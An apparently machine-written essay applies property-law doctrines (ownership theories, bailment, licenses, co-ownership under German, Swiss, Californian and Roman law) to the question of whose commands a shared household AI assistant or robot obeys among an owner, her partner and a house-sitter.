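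Courts have also struggled to infer an owner's plans. In a line of Ontario cases, a squatter can't gain title to land by occupying it unless the occupation conflicts with the owner's plans for it. If the owner only wants to keep the weeds down until it is time to sell, farming the land doesn't conflict with her plans. English courts have abandoned this test, and one Ontario court found a "hint of artificiality, and even mysticism" in the idea that an owner uses land by waiting to sell it. An assistant has to work out Ana's plans from a few commands while Ben waits, without the witnesses and weeks of thought that judges had in these cases.

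A more basic criticism is that owners can define their agendas as broadly as they like. In *Jacque v. Steenberg Homes* (Wisconsin, 1997), a company hauled a mobile home across an elderly couple's field after they had refused permission, and the couple won punitive damages although the crossing did no measurable harm. The field was covered in snow, so the crossing didn't interfere with farming. Katz thinks the decision was most likely wrong, but suggests it could be defended on the ground that the couple wanted to protect their title, which they mistakenly thought the crossing might endanger. Dorfman (2010), in *Private Ownership*, replies that the more one stretches the agenda to cover such cases, the closer the theory comes to the exclusion view it was meant to replace. Ana could exploit this by defining her agenda as "a speaker that does what I want", since Ben's orders would then be consistent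 with it exactly when she agreed with them.

Katz limits an owner's agenda in one way that would help Ben. An owner who shuts somebody out only from spite hasn't set an agenda that deserves protection. In a later paper, *The Regulative Function of Property Rights*, Katz (2011) describes this account of ownership as restricting the kinds of questions an owner may consider, while leaving the answers to her. In this quarrel, Ana may consider what the speaker is for and who needs to use it, but not how to get back at Ben.

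Courts haven't applied the limit on spite consistently. A Michigan court held in 1888 that a fence built out of spite to block a neighbor's light could be torn down, while an Ohio court refused to intervene because doing so would enforce a "rule of morals". An assistant would first have to know whether Ana is removing Ben out of spite or because she has found him reading her messages, and her command would be the same either way. The limit on spite therefore fails the second condition for a successful rule, that the assistant can learn the facts.

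### From owning to commanding

With the theories in view, Ana's argument looks like this:

1. Ana owns the assistant.
2. An owner may decide who uses a thing and how.
3. Giving the assistant an order is a way of using it.
4. So Ana may decide whose orders the assistant follows.

The first step holds for the speaker but not for most of the rest of the assistant. Katz holds that an owner's position can neither come from somebody else's nor be subordinate to it. Katz compares this with a city, which is not sovereign because its powers come from the province, which can take them away. Ana is a proper owner of the speaker, but her position with respect to the service is closer to the city's, because her access to Alexa comes from Amazon, which can end it.

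This doesn't settle the question, because Ana's position can be weak against Amazon and still be better than Ben's or anyone else's in the house. There are three reasons to let it count.

One advantage of the ownership rule is its clarity. It identifies a single person as the one to obey, and a receipt will often show who she is. The layers of ownership make the rule less clear, but the family or the manufacturer can choose one layer and keep to it.

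A better reason is that somebody has to decide about orders nobody foresaw. Suppose Ben tells the assistant to read every email from Mia's school aloud at dinner. No list of permissions is likely to cover that. Under residuarity, Ana decides, because she keeps whatever rights she hasn't given away. Without a rule like this, the decision goes to whoever spoke last. But residuarity gives Ana only what is left, so it doesn't justify overriding a permission she has granted for good or an agreement she and Ben have made.

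The third reason is responsibility. Under Amazon's conditions, customers accept responsibility for all activities under their account, while the Alexa terms limit Amazon's own total liability to $50 unless the law requires more. If the assistant places an unwanted order, Ana has to deal with it, so it seems fair that she should also have control. Washington and Friedman's finding that people blame owners for what their property does supports this view. But the contract makes the account holder responsible, even if someone else owns the device. In the home where Ben registered the speaker, he has accepted responsibility for what Ana's property does, so the argument favors him.

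Responsibility for the assistant also justifies less control than Ana wants. A dog's owner may have to pay for its bites, which is a good reason to let her hold the leash, but not to let her decide where the neighbors walk.

### Authority over people

The main objection is to the third step. Ownership is a right over a thing, but some orders to an assistant affect people, who don't belong to its owner. When Ana asks for a recipe, she is only using her speaker, much as she would use a cookbook. But when she tells it to turn the heating down at ten, she decides how warm Ben will be while he works, and when she asks what Dev said last night, she is finding out about him.

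Katz compares owners to sovereigns, but argues that owners set the agenda for a resource and, unlike sovereigns, cannot govern other people's conduct by imposing obligations on them. Dorfman comes closer to treating ownership as authority over people, because in Dorfman's account an owner determines what rights and duties others have toward an object. But that authority extends only to the object. Ana's ownership of the speaker lets her decide whether Ben may touch it, but not when he goes to bed.

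In *State v. Shack* (1971), the Supreme Court of New Jersey applied a similar limit to land. A farmer had refused entry to two men who came to offer services and legal help to migrant workers living on his farm, and the state prosecuted the men for trespass. The court reversed their convictions, holding that title to land "cannot include dominion over the destiny of persons" whom the owner permits to come onto it. Katz reads the case more narrowly, as one in which the visits didn't interfere with the farming, but on either reading the farmer owned the land and still had no right to keep the two men out.

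The case concerned land and essential services in one American state, so it applies to a kitchen speaker only by analogy. But if owning a farm doesn't bring control over its residents' lives, owning a speaker can hardly do so. Ben and the children also have a stronger connection to the house than the workers had to the farm, because they live there as family and not as a favor from Ana.

Exclusion theorists might answer that Ana isn't commanding anybody. She controls a speaker and a thermostat, and Ben can still put on a sweater. This is formally correct, but the American philosopher Morris Cohen attacked the same answer in a 1927 essay that Dorfman discusses. He argued that people who own what others need to live on can in practice extract work and money from them, much as a government collects taxes. Katz and Dorfman both deny that this makes ownership a form of sovereignty, and Katz distinguishes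 an owner's leverage from a sovereign's authority. The distinction is sound, but it doesn't support Ana's argument that she has a right to decide about the heating. If she has only leverage, the assistant has no reason to treat her order as better than Ben's.

Cohen had railroads and gas companies in mind when he worried that "the wealthy few determine the mode of life of the many", but money is unequally distributed within families too. Suppose Ben had given up his job to look after Mia. He would be at home all day and would probably use the assistant more than anyone, while Ana's salary would pay for every device in the house. An owner-wins rule would then give her command of the place where he works. Dev and Mia have almost no chance of owning anything expensive. The link between spending and ownership is also arbitrary, since Ana's single payment bought her the speaker and Ben's $240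 a year hasn't bought him any part of it. Some legal systems correct for this by treating what either spouse buys as shared, but a rule based only on the receipt would not.

Despite these objections, owning the speaker still supports Ana's say over where it stands, whether it stays plugged in, who may use it, and any other decisions about it that nobody else has a claim to make. She needs another basis for controlling the heating, such as an agreement with Ben. Owning the speaker doesn't entitle her to hear Dev's conversation.

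Ana can tell Ben to stop using her speaker, as she could ask him to stop borrowing her car. But if the same account runs the heating, the lights and the front-door lock, removing him from it also takes away his control over the place where he lives, and owning the speaker doesn't justify that. As the family connects more of the house to the speaker, owning it justifies a smaller share of the orders. Companies could reduce the problem by letting owners remove someone from the speaker without removing them from everything else.

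### The bar on harmful use

Defenders of ownership can reply that it never included a right to hurt people. Honoré listed the prohibition of harmful use among the eleven incidents of ownership. In the passage that Chambers quotes, the owner of an umbrella may use it, lend it, sell it or leave it by will, but no country lets him poke his neighbor in the ribs with it. Ana could accept the same limit and claim command of the assistant for every purpose except harming someone.

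This deals with the worst cases, such as an order to lock Ben out on a freezing night or to play an alarm in Dev's room until he apologizes. Amazon's acceptable use policy similarly prohibits unlawful, malicious or dangerous activity (Amazon, 2026). But that policy is part of a contract between the company and its customer. If Ana breaks it, Amazon can end her access, and Ben loses the assistant too.

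Katz distinguishes limits that come from outside ownership from limits that are part of it. The law against murder restricts what a gun owner may do with her gun, but it is a separate duty and doesn't change what she owns. A restrictive covenant, a binding promise about how an owner may use a piece of land, reduces her authority itself. If the bar on harm is an outside duty, Ana's order to lock the door is a valid exercise of ownership, though she ought not to have given it, and a court can deal with her afterwards. If the bar limits her authority, the order was never valid and the assistant has nothing to obey. The distinction makes no practical difference for a hammer, which can't refuse, but an assistant can, and Ben would be outside in the cold for a long time before a court heard him. That is a strong reason to build the limit into command authority, even if lawyers prefer to keep it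 outside ownership. Honoré's list and the sentence from *State v. Shack* both give some support to building it in.

The reply is much less useful in ordinary quarrels. Losing the end of a story doesn't count as harm to Mia under property law. Reading Dev's conversation might harm him, but Ana will answer that a parent should know, and a ban on harmful use doesn't specify what parents may know. The heating is harder still, because Ben will say that a cold room is harmful and Ana will say that it lowers the gas bill. A room at 50 degrees could make somebody ill, while at 62 Ben would only need a sweater. Somewhere in that range, the question changes from whether Ana has harmed Ben to whether he had any claim to set the temperature. They would have to settle that before they could tell whether her order wronged him.

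## What may a guest, house-sitter or borrower order the assistant to do?

Ruth owns nothing in Ana's house and pays for none of it, but she is the only person there while the family is away. Property law has long had rules for people who hold things that belong to someone else, and these are more useful to Ruth than a rule that the owner decides. The owner rule ranks her below Ana, but it doesn't help when Ana is asleep in another time zone, or when the conflicting order comes from a neighbor or from Ben on his phone.

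### Ranking people who don't own the thing

In the English case of *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith's shop to learn its value. The apprentice took out the stones and offered him a few pence. When the boy refused, the apprentice gave back only the empty socket. The court held that the boy could recover the value of the stones from the goldsmith, because a finder has a better right to what he finds than anyone except the rightful owner, and the goldsmith was not the owner.

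English lawyers call title relative. Rostill (2016), in *Fundamentals of Property Law*, argues that anyone who takes possession of a movable thing acquires a property interest in it, even if someone else has a better one. Suppose Ana alone owns a home robot and leaves it with Ruth, her house-sitter. Ana then has the best claim to it, followed by Ruth, then everyone else. Applying this ranking to commands is this reference's own step. Oddly, it puts Ben, who lives in the house, below Ruth unless Ana has given him some authority over the robot. Living there gives him a claim to a say over the heating and the front door, but not over Ana's robot.

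Smith (2014), in *The Elements of Possession*, treats possession as a default rule that is easy to apply. It shows other people whose decisions about a thing come first, and it gives way where title or a more detailed rule applies. Part of the explanation comes from game theory. When two people want the same thing, each does best by taking it while the other backs down, and both do worst if they fight. If everyone leaves things with whoever already has them, nobody has to fight. A robot with a camera can usually see who has a thing, but would find it harder to tell who paid for it.

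Holding a thing doesn't always amount to possessing it. Under section 855 of the German Civil Code, a person who controls a thing for someone else, in that person's household or business or in a similar relationship, and who must therefore follow that person's instructions about it, is not its possessor. Only the other person is. A housekeeper pushing Ana's vacuum cleaner has custody of it, in the sense used here. Roman law treated enslaved people and children under their father's power in a similar way. According to the Max Planck Encyclopedia of European Private Law, the law attributed whatever they controlled to the owner or the father. (How far parents today control a child's things is a separate question.)

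German lawyers disagree about whether section 855 covers a friend who is helping out. *Der Besitz bei Gefälligkeiten* (Hülsmann 2023), an article on who possesses things when people do each other favors, reports that the Federal Court of Justice requires a legal relationship and social dependence, while most scholars require neither. Hülsmann agrees with the court that a mere favor isn't enough, but doesn't think social dependence is necessary. In one of the article's examples, a woman who borrows her brother's binoculars for a trip to Africa possesses them, because she uses them as independently as any borrower would. In another, a man on safari briefly hands a friend his binoculars to look at a herd of elephants, and the owner still possesses them.

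The binoculars example fits Ana's visitors quite well. A dinner guest who asks the robot to bring the salt is like the friend looking at the elephants, and Ana remains in charge. Ruth, who is alone with the robot for two weeks, is more like the sister in Africa. If Ruth had only custody, Ana would decide everything, but as a possessor Ruth can make some decisions herself. The terms of the loan determine which ones.

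### How a bailment works

Common-law countries would call Ruth's two weeks with the robot a bailment. It works like this:

1. Delivery. Ana gives Ruth possession of the robot. They don't need a contract, and Ruth doesn't have to pay.
2. Acceptance. Ruth must intend to take control. If Ana left the robot switched off in a closet and never mentioned it, Ruth probably hasn't accepted it.
3. Purpose. Ana hands the robot over for a reason, such as keeping the house running.
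4. Care. American courts differ on how much care Ruth owes. According to *12.6 Summary and Exercises*, from an open textbook, some ask for ordinary care in every case. Others ask who benefits, and demand extraordinary care if only the bailee does. Ruth gets a free place to stay and Ana gets her plants watered, so ordinary care seems right under either approach.
5. Return. LawShelf, an American site for law courses, describes every bailee as strictly liable for returning the thing to its true owner. If Ruth hands the robot to a man who claims to be Ana's brother and isn't, his being very convincing is no excuse.
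6. Use beyond the purpose. A bailee who converts the thing, which roughly means treating it as her own, is liable as an insurer would be. If Ruth rents the robot to a neighbor and it falls down his stairs, she pays even if nobody was careless.

Ruth needs Ana's consent to pass the robot on, because section 603 of the German Civil Code bars a borrower from letting a third party use the borrowed thing without the lender's permission.

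How soon Ana can have the robot back depends on what she promised. In English law, a bailor can demand the thing at any time unless she has made a binding promise to leave it with the bailee for a fixed term. German law protects a borrower more. If Ana lends the robot for two weeks, Ruth must return it when the two weeks are up, and section 605 lets Ana end the loan earlier only for listed reasons, such as an unforeseen need of her own, use that breaches the agreement, or serious neglect. If the loan has no stated length and its purpose doesn't imply one, Ana can ask for the robot back at any time.

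### Ruth's five orders

Suppose Ana has asked Ruth to stay in the house for the first two weeks of January, water the plants and make sure the pipes don't freeze. Ana has told the robot the dates and why Ruth is there. The robot can control the heating and the front door, buy things, and play back recordings from its microphone and camera.

No source applies bailment to orders like Ruth's, so the following analysis is this reference's own. Most of the orders can be sorted by asking whether the order serves the purpose for which Ana lent the robot, and whether its effects will be over when Ruth gives the robot back.

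Ruth first tells the robot to keep the house at 68 degrees after ten at night, which overrides Ana's schedule. The robot should comply, because anyone living in a house in January needs heat and Ruth is there partly to keep the pipes from freezing. But a borrower should return a thing as she received it, apart from ordinary wear, so Ruth's setting should lapse on her last day and Ana's schedule should resume. An assistant can restore the earlier settings more reliably than most borrowers do.

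Next, Ruth tells the robot to buy groceries. The loan covers Ana's robot but not her money, so the robot should order whatever Ruth wants and charge it to Ruth's card. Ana's instruction to buy nothing is most sensibly read as a limit on spending Ana's money.

The same approach works for the water under the sink. Under section 601 of the German Civil Code, a borrower bears the customary costs of maintaining the borrowed thing, including feed for an animal. For other outlays, the Code applies its rules on acting for someone else without authorization, which fits calling a plumber to an absent owner's kitchen. Ruth clearly has to pay for her own groceries, but the plumber may turn out to be Ana's expense. The robot can book the plumber on Ruth's card without working out who owes the money, and the two women can settle up later. That fails if Ruth can't cover the bill, so Ana would be wise to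 authorize a sum for emergencies before she leaves.

Ruth, who is house-sitting for Ana, might ask the robot to let in a friend. If he has come for dinner, the robot should open the door, since people who live somewhere have visitors. It can also fetch him a glass when he asks, because this is like borrowing someone's binoculars for a minute. But if Ruth wants to go skiing for the second week and give him his own door code, she is handing over both the house and the robot. The robot should wait until Ana agrees, because Ana chose Ruth to look after them.

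The fourth order is to play back last week's recordings. If Ruth gives it in the first week of January, the recordings are of the family at home, talking near a robot they weren't planning to lend to anyone, and she doesn't need to hear them to water the plants. By the second week, the recordings are from her own stay, and she may have a good reason to check who came to the door on Tuesday.

Finally, she orders the robot to remove Ben as a user. It should refuse, because the removal serves none of Ana's purposes and would outlast the loan. Ana is entitled to get the robot back with its list of users intact.

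Ruth may still have a reasonable complaint about Ben, for instance, if he keeps driving the robot around the living room from his hotel to see what she is doing. Section 862 of the German Civil Code lets a possessor demand that someone stop disturbing her possession, and Ben, who doesn't own the robot, ranks below her for these two weeks. The robot could therefore block his remote driving and camera access until the loan ends, but leave his account alone.

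All of this depends on Ana having stated a purpose, and many people would say only "look after the place." Even so, the purpose of a loan is easier to learn than an owner's whole agenda for a thing, because lending normally involves a conversation. The assistant could also ask Ana for the dates and the reason when she adds Ruth as a guest.

### When Ana overrules Ruth from the beach

On the third night Ana opens the app, sees that the house is at 68 degrees, and sets it to 58. If she had lent Ruth a car, she could ask for it back, but she couldn't steer it from another country while Ruth was driving. The rules on recalling a loan cover taking the thing back, but they don't directly cover a lender who leaves it where it is and overrules the borrower one order at a time.

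Ana's power to end the loan tonight doesn't clearly include the smaller power to offer Ruth a cooler house instead. If Ana ended the loan, the plants would die and the pipes might freeze, so she has a reason to think before she does it. She could change one setting every night without losing anything.

A workable rule would treat the two kinds of loan differently. If Ana can recall the robot at will, it should obey her countermand but tell Ruth immediately, so that Ruth can decide whether to stay on those terms. If Ana has promised Ruth two weeks, the robot should obey the countermand only if Ana has a reason that would let her end the loan early, for instance that Ruth is heating the house with the windows open. Under either kind of loan, the robot shouldn't let the house become dangerously cold while Ruth is still sleeping in it.

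German law gives some support to restraining Ana. Under sections 858 to 863 of the Civil Code, someone who takes a thing from its possessor against her will generally acts unlawfully, even if he is entitled to it. So if Ruth refuses to return the robot, Ana has to go to court rather than take it back herself. The text doesn't settle whether shutting the robot down through an app interferes with Ruth's possession. For Ruth, a shutdown would be much like having the robot taken, since it would no longer do anything.

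Ana has a counterargument under section 855. Hülsmann explains that a holder has mere custody only if the other person can access the thing at any time without obstruction, and reports a view that distance need not prevent this. So the more Ana can do through the app, the more Ruth resembles the housekeeper with the vacuum cleaner. But the section also requires that Ruth herself be bound to follow Ana's instructions, and she isn't bound just because the robot obeys Ana. If she were, a manufacturer could change a borrower's legal status with a software update.

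### An assistant that nobody hands over

The robot suits bailment because Ruth can physically possess it. While she has the house, she possesses the kitchen speaker just as she possesses the toaster. But Ana hasn't handed over Alexa, which runs on Amazon's servers, and she can still use it from the beach while Ruth uses it in the kitchen. Bailment requires delivery, so Ruth is not a bailee of Alexa and has no Alexa to return at the end of the fortnight.

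Possession also assumes that one person's control excludes others, and Rostill requires a sufficient degree of exclusive physical control. But a cloud assistant can answer Ruth, Ben and Mia at the same time. People can possess a thing jointly, but section 866 of the German Civil Code gives joint possessors no possessory protection against each other in disputes over how far each may use it, which is the kind of dispute a household would want help with.

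Nor does talking to a device amount to possessing it. If speech were enough, a television commercial could take possession of the kitchen.

Some American scholars want to extend bailment to the cloud anyway. In *The New Bailments*, D'Onfro (2022) argues that people who store photos with Apple or documents with Amazon expect reasonable care, as they would when entrusting belongings to anyone else, so courts should treat cloud storage as a potential bailment. The parties to a bailment can adjust the duty of care by contract but can't disclaim it entirely. Most of the 58 cloud storage contracts D'Onfro collected included general disclaimers of liability for lost data, which are inconsistent with that duty. Courts have had few chances to consider the question, partly because so many disputes go to arbitration, as customers' disputes with Amazon now do. Grimmelmann and Mulligan (2023) also treat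 cloud storage as a bailment, as part of a wider argument for applying ordinary personal-property law to data.

Newman (2024), in *Getting Possessive About Data*, accepts that a digital file is enough of a thing to be the subject of property rights, but denies that possession-based rules suit it, since people can use a file without keeping anyone else out. Newman and Smith (2024), in *Capturing Intangibles in a Property Restatement*, note that stealing a bag deprives the owner of it, whereas copying data leaves the owner's data in place. They would let people sue for conversion of some intangibles, but only over a complete loss of access, and they think extending bailment to intangibles would cause more trouble than it prevented. By contrast, Marinotti (2022), in *Possessing Intangibles*, denies that possession has ever required physical control.

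Newman's objection seems right for assistants, which several people normally use at once. But Ruth's position would hardly change even if D'Onfro were right. In a cloud bailment, Amazon would be the bailee and Ana the bailor of her recordings, so Amazon would owe her a duty to look after them. That could help Ana if Amazon lost the recordings, but it has no bearing on whether the speaker should play them to a house-sitter. Marinotti's view doesn't help Ruth either. If people can possess a service without physically controlling anything, the most likely possessor is Ana, because she controls the account.

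### A guest's license

A license describes Ruth's position at the kitchen speaker better than a bailment does. In property law, a license is permission to do something with another person's property that would otherwise be wrongful. Under American law, a driver who leaves her car and keys with a valet makes him a bailee. If she parks in an unattended garage instead, she typically gets only a license or a lease of the space, because the garage never takes control of the car. Ruth's position with Alexa is roughly like that of the driver using the garage. She may use it, as may everyone else who has permission, but she does not possess it.

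Most of the reasoning about her five orders still holds after this change. Newman (2015), in *Bailment and the Property/Contract Interface*, treats the license as part of bailment and uses it to explain why a bailee is liable for departing from the agreed use. Smith (2016), in *Smith on Newman on Bailments*, describes a bailee as having a license to do certain things with the item and violating the owner's rights by going beyond it. So the scope of Ana's permission already determined the answer for most of the orders to the robot, and it can do the same for the speaker. Without possession, however, Ruth no longer ranks above Ben and has no possessor's claim to stop him from interfering.

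Licenses also suit visitors who stay for an evening. Any number of people can hold one at the same time, each with a different scope, and Ana doesn't have to spell out every one. Smith's work on possession borrows the economist Yoram Barzel's example of a restaurant that doesn't charge separately for salt and lets customers help themselves within a certain range. Similarly, a guest may ask the speaker for the weather or a ten-minute timer, but he may not have it order him a television.

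A license gives a guest less authority when her orders affect other people. Like Mia, she has a liberty to talk to the speaker but no power to make her order override somebody else's. This made little difference while Ruth was alone in the house, because the heating affected nobody else. If she comes for a weekend while the family is at home, turning up the heating affects Ben too, and permission to use the speaker doesn't cover that. Ana would have to delegate the decision to Ruth, which is closer to appointing an agent than to lending a thing.

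The license also doesn't determine which of two guests takes priority. If Ruth and her friend both have permission to play music, both are acting within it even when they ask for different songs. The convention behind possession may help, even though neither of them possesses the speaker. Smith's examples of everyday possession include theater seats, which people normally keep until the end of the show. An assistant could likewise let one person's song finish before starting the next person's. This rule is easy to apply, and most people would accept it unless someone put on a playlist that lasted for hours.

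Permission must also come from someone with the standing to give it. Ana can give permission for the robot because she owns it. It is much less clear who can give permission for a service that Ben pays for and that runs on Ana's account in the house they share. If Ana tells the assistant that Ruth can set the heating this weekend and Ben tells it that she can't, Ruth's authority depends on which of her hosts outranks the other.

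## When two people share an assistant, whose order wins?

Suppose Ana and Ben own an assistant together. They each paid half for the speaker and the thermostat, and the company's software gives them identical powers. If Ana says that Ruth can set the heating and Ben says that she can't, neither owner outranks the other. Lawyers have had rules for co-owners since ancient Rome, and they differ even between neighboring countries. None of these rules was written for assistants, so applying them here is this reference's own extension.

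### What co-owners may do without asking each other

Under the common law, each co-owner may use and enjoy the whole property as a sole owner would, subject only to the other co-owners' equal right to do the same. *Georgia v. Randolph* (2006), a US Supreme Court decision about police searches, quotes a standard treatise on land for this rule. Ana and Ben may therefore each use the speaker whenever they like. This works unless they both want to use it at the same time.

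The court explains that if co-owners can't resolve a disagreement, any of them, "even the most unreasonable", can get a court to partition the property and end the co-ownership, regardless of who has the better case.

German law gives co-owners a similar way out, set out in LawEuro's *Title 17. Co-ownership* (2021), an English text of sections 741 to 758 of the German Civil Code. If the thing can be split into equal parts without losing value, the owners split it and draw lots for the parts. Otherwise they sell it and divide the money. A speaker can't be split this way, so Ana and Ben would sell theirs, perhaps for $40, and take $20 each, which wouldn't settle their argument about the heating.

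Partition affects how Ana and Ben bargain. Either can threaten to force a sale, but if Ben is at home all day and relies on the speaker, he would lose more from it than Ana would, so the threat gives her more leverage.

German law also has rules for co-owners who continue to share a thing. Each may use it as long as this doesn't impair the others' use. They administer it jointly, but any one of them may take the measures needed to preserve it without the others' consent. Under section 745, a majority may decide on its proper administration and use, with votes weighted by the size of each owner's share. The majority can't make a substantial change to the thing, and the owners can dispose of the whole of it only by acting together. If they have neither an agreement nor a majority decision, each can demand an arrangement that reasonably serves everyone's interests.

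Under section 748, co-owners bear the costs of maintaining and using the thing in proportion to their shares. If the subscription counts as such a cost, Ben could ask Ana for half of what he pays, but his payments would not give him extra votes.

In Switzerland, any co-owner can handle ordinary administration alone, including repairs and the contracts needed for them, according to article 647a of Lawbrary's *Swiss Civil Code*. Under article 647b, major acts, such as changing how the owners use the thing, require a majority of the owners who also hold a majority of the shares. If Ana owned 60% of the assistant, she could decide on its proper administration by herself in Germany. In Switzerland, either she or Ben could handle ordinary matters alone, but she would need his agreement for anything major because one owner out of two is not a majority.

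Under Austrian law, a co-owner's objection can limit even everyday use of a shared thing. *VO Sachenrecht 9 Eigentum IV* (2023), a set of lecture slides from the University of Vienna, explains that a co-owner who uses more than a fair share must stop if another objects. So Ben may listen to the news on the assistant for six hours a day until Ana objects.

California has separate rules for spouses. If Ana and Ben were married and lived there, a speaker they bought from their earnings would normally be community property. Section 1100 of the Family Code, as reproduced in Thurman Arnold's *FC section 1100*, lets either spouse manage and control community personal property, and dispose of it during life as if it were their own separate property. But neither may give it away or sell it for less than fair value without the other's written consent. USLegal's *How is community property managed* (2016)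 adds that neither may sell the home's furniture, furnishings or fittings at any price without written consent. Counsel Stack's *California Statutes* lists the section as last amended in 1993, so the 2016 summary should still hold.

Ana could sell the couple's shares in a company on her own at a fair price, but she couldn't sell the kitchen table that way. The same limit probably covers the thermostat on the wall, as a fitting, and it might cover the speaker if a court called it a furnishing. Either spouse could still operate both devices every day.

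According to FindLaw's *California Code, Family Code*, Section 1100 also requires each spouse to give the other equal access, on request, to records that bear on the value and character of their shared assets and debts. So Ben could probably ask what Ana has had the assistant buy with their money, though the duty wouldn't cover everything she has said to it.

### Enslaved people with several owners

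Modern co-ownership rules mostly concern things that can't take orders. Roman law also let people buy, sell and jointly own other human beings. Its rules on co-owned slaves show how jurists reasoned about orders from several owners, but they are no model for treating anyone.

According to *Special Cases (cont.)* (2010), a chapter on Roman slave law, the general principles of common ownership applied to an enslaved person with several owners, and each owner's rights were somewhat limited by those of the others. For example, to protect the other owners, one owner could not have the enslaved person tortured except in a matter of common interest.

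In Roman law, an enslaved person with two owners normally acquired things for both in proportion to their shares, but if he made a contract in the name of one owner, that owner alone benefited. Jurists disagreed about what happened when one owner had ordered the contract but the enslaved person hadn't named him. Gaius, a second-century jurist, recorded the dispute (*Gai Institutiones or Institutes of Roman Law*, ed. Edward Poste, 1904, 3.167 to 167a). His own school held that the order had the same effect as naming the owner, so the owner who gave it acquired everything. The rival school held that both owners acquired, as if nobody had given an order.

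The two schools disagreed about who got the benefit, not about whose order the person had to obey, but their arguments are still useful for spending. Suppose Ben tells the shared assistant to buy a $90 coffee grinder. By the reasoning of Gaius's school, the grinder belongs to Ben, and it seems fair that he should pay for it. On the rival view, Ana would own half of a grinder she never asked for. If purchases belong to whoever ordered them, the assistant can obey both partners without making either pay for what the other wanted. This rule doesn't work for heating, because the assistant can't set the room to 23 degrees for Ben alone if Ana is in it too.

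Another Roman rule did deal with conflict. In the *Digest*, the collection of jurists' writings that the emperor Justinian issued in 533, Papinian reports an older view that no co-owner may do anything to shared property against another's will (10.3.28). Where rights are equal, the one who forbids an act is in the stronger position.

Papinian then adds rules about timing. A co-owner who could have objected to the work but kept quiet can't have it removed once it is finished, though he may claim compensation. If he agreed to the work, he can't claim compensation either. But if the work was done while he was away and it harms him, the co-owner who did it has to undo it. So if Ana rewrites all the household's routines while Ben is on a work trip, and he objects when he gets home, the assistant should restore the old ones. This is much easier than undoing physical work, which in Rome might have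 meant knocking down a wall.

### Three procedures for Ana and Ben

These laws suggest three ways for an assistant to handle two equal owners:

1. Either may order. The assistant carries out each order as it comes, so a later one replaces an earlier one. This resembles the California rule on managing community property and the Swiss rule on ordinary administration.
2. Either may forbid. The assistant carries out an order unless the other owner objects. This is Papinian's rule.
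3. The majority decides. The assistant carries out an order if owners holding more than half the shares support it, as in Germany.

Majority rule adds very little when there are only two owners. Let Ana's share be $s$ and Ben's be $1-s$. An order goes through only if the shares behind it add up to more than $\tfrac{1}{2}$. When $s = \tfrac{1}{2}$, neither has a majority alone, so each has a veto. When $s$ is even slightly above $\tfrac{1}{2}$, Ana can pass any order alone, and Ben can't pass any without her. If the speaker cost $100 and she paid $51, she would decide everything that a majority can decide.

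German law presumes equal shares in case of doubt, and most couples don't keep track of how much each of them paid for a speaker. For these couples, majority rule would usually give each partner a veto.

Requiring a majority of all the shares is stricter than Papinian's veto in one respect, because it treats silence as refusal. Under Papinian's rule, Ana can dim the lights while Ben is asleep, since he hasn't forbidden it. Under the majority rule, the lights stay on until he wakes up and agrees. An assistant that followed the majority rule strictly would soon be too frustrating to live with.

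Adding a third owner makes majority rule work, but not necessarily in the way the family intended. Suppose Ana and Ben keep 49% each and give their son Dev 2%. Any two of the three can now outvote the third, so Dev has as much voting power as either parent and decides every dispute between them. The Swiss requirement of a majority of both owners and shares doesn't change this, because Dev and one parent are two of the three owners and hold 51% of the shares.

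### Eighteen degrees or twenty-three

Ana wants the house at 18 °C (64 °F) and Ben wants it at 23 °C (73 °F).

If either person can give orders, Ana sets the thermostat to 18, Ben sets it to 23, and Ana changes it back when she notices. The house may take an hour to warm up, so possibly neither gets the temperature they asked for. The rule always produces an instruction, but it favors whoever is more stubborn or goes to bed later. Locking each setting for a few hours would stop the flipping, though they would then race to set it first.

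If either person may forbid a change, the thermostat stays at its current setting. At 18, Ben needs Ana's agreement to raise it, and at 23, she needs his to lower it. Ana's old schedule makes it unclear what counts as the current setting. The drop at ten o'clock could be a new change each night, which Ben may forbid, or an existing arrangement, which he needs her consent to alter. The outcome of the dispute depends on which it is, and Papinian's rule doesn't settle that.

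The assistant could set the temperature to the average, 20.5, but then both have a reason to exaggerate. If Ben asks for 28, the average with Ana's 18 is 23, which is what he wanted. Ana can then ask for 8, which brings the average back to 18, but by then their requests have little to do with what either of them finds comfortable.

A better method starts from a baseline that they choose while they are on good terms, say 20 degrees, and gives each of them a veto over every degree of movement away from it. If $a$ and $b$ are the temperatures they ask for and $d$ is the baseline, the result is

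$$t = \operatorname{median}(a, b, d)$$

If Ana asks for 18 and Ben asks for 23, the house stays at the baseline of 20, because Ben vetoes any drop and Ana vetoes any rise. If she wants 21 on a cold day and he wants 23, the temperature rises to 21, since she vetoes anything higher. Ben gains nothing by exaggerating, because even if he asked for 28, he would still get 20 in the first case and 21 in the second. However, they have to agree on the baseline beforehand, and couples who can do that may not need much help from a formula.

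When owners have no majority, German law suggests a more flexible solution, an arrangement that reasonably serves everybody's interests. If the radiators have separate controls, the assistant could heat the room where Ben works to 23 degrees and leave the rest of the house at 18. That is probably the best result available, and a considerate person would think of it without any law. If no such solution exists, the assistant has to weigh Ana's gas bill against Ben's cold hands. It would then be comparing people's needs, which Hume wanted property rules to avoid, and both Ana and Ben would have a reason to plead their case.

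They could also take turns, with Ana choosing on odd dates and Ben on even ones. German judges have disagreed about rotation for jointly acquired pets. The insurer ARAG, in *Verbrauchertipps aus der Tierwelt* (2024), reports that the regional court in Frankenthal favored alternating care, while the one in Potsdam refused to order two-week turns with a dog. In the Potsdam case, the woman had mostly looked after the dog since her partner moved out, and she had to pay him compensation. A thermostat is easier to share than a dog because it doesn't have to move between homes or adjust to different people. Taking turns also does well on the three conditions for a successful rule. It puts one person in charge each day, the assistant needs only a calendar to apply it, and Ben has little reason to call Ana's day unfair when the next day is his.

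### Wiping the assistant's memory

Suppose the assistant has stored two years of household information, including routines, shopping lists, Mia's allergies and who promised to call the school. Ana tells it to delete everything, but Ben tells it not to.

Taking turns doesn't work for wiping the assistant's memory, because if Ana wipes it on Monday, Ben can't bring it back on Tuesday. Letting either of them give the order alone has the same problem, since the first wipe is permanent, whereas a thermostat setting lasts only until the next order.

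| Procedure | 18 or 23 degrees | Wiping the memory |
|---|---|---|
| Either may order | The latest order stands until the other person changes it | The first order to wipe settles it |
| Either may forbid | The baseline stays | The memory stays |
| Majority, equal shares | The baseline stays | The memory stays |
| Majority, 51% to 49% | The larger owner chooses | The larger owner can wipe it, unless the rules bar a majority from making substantial changes |

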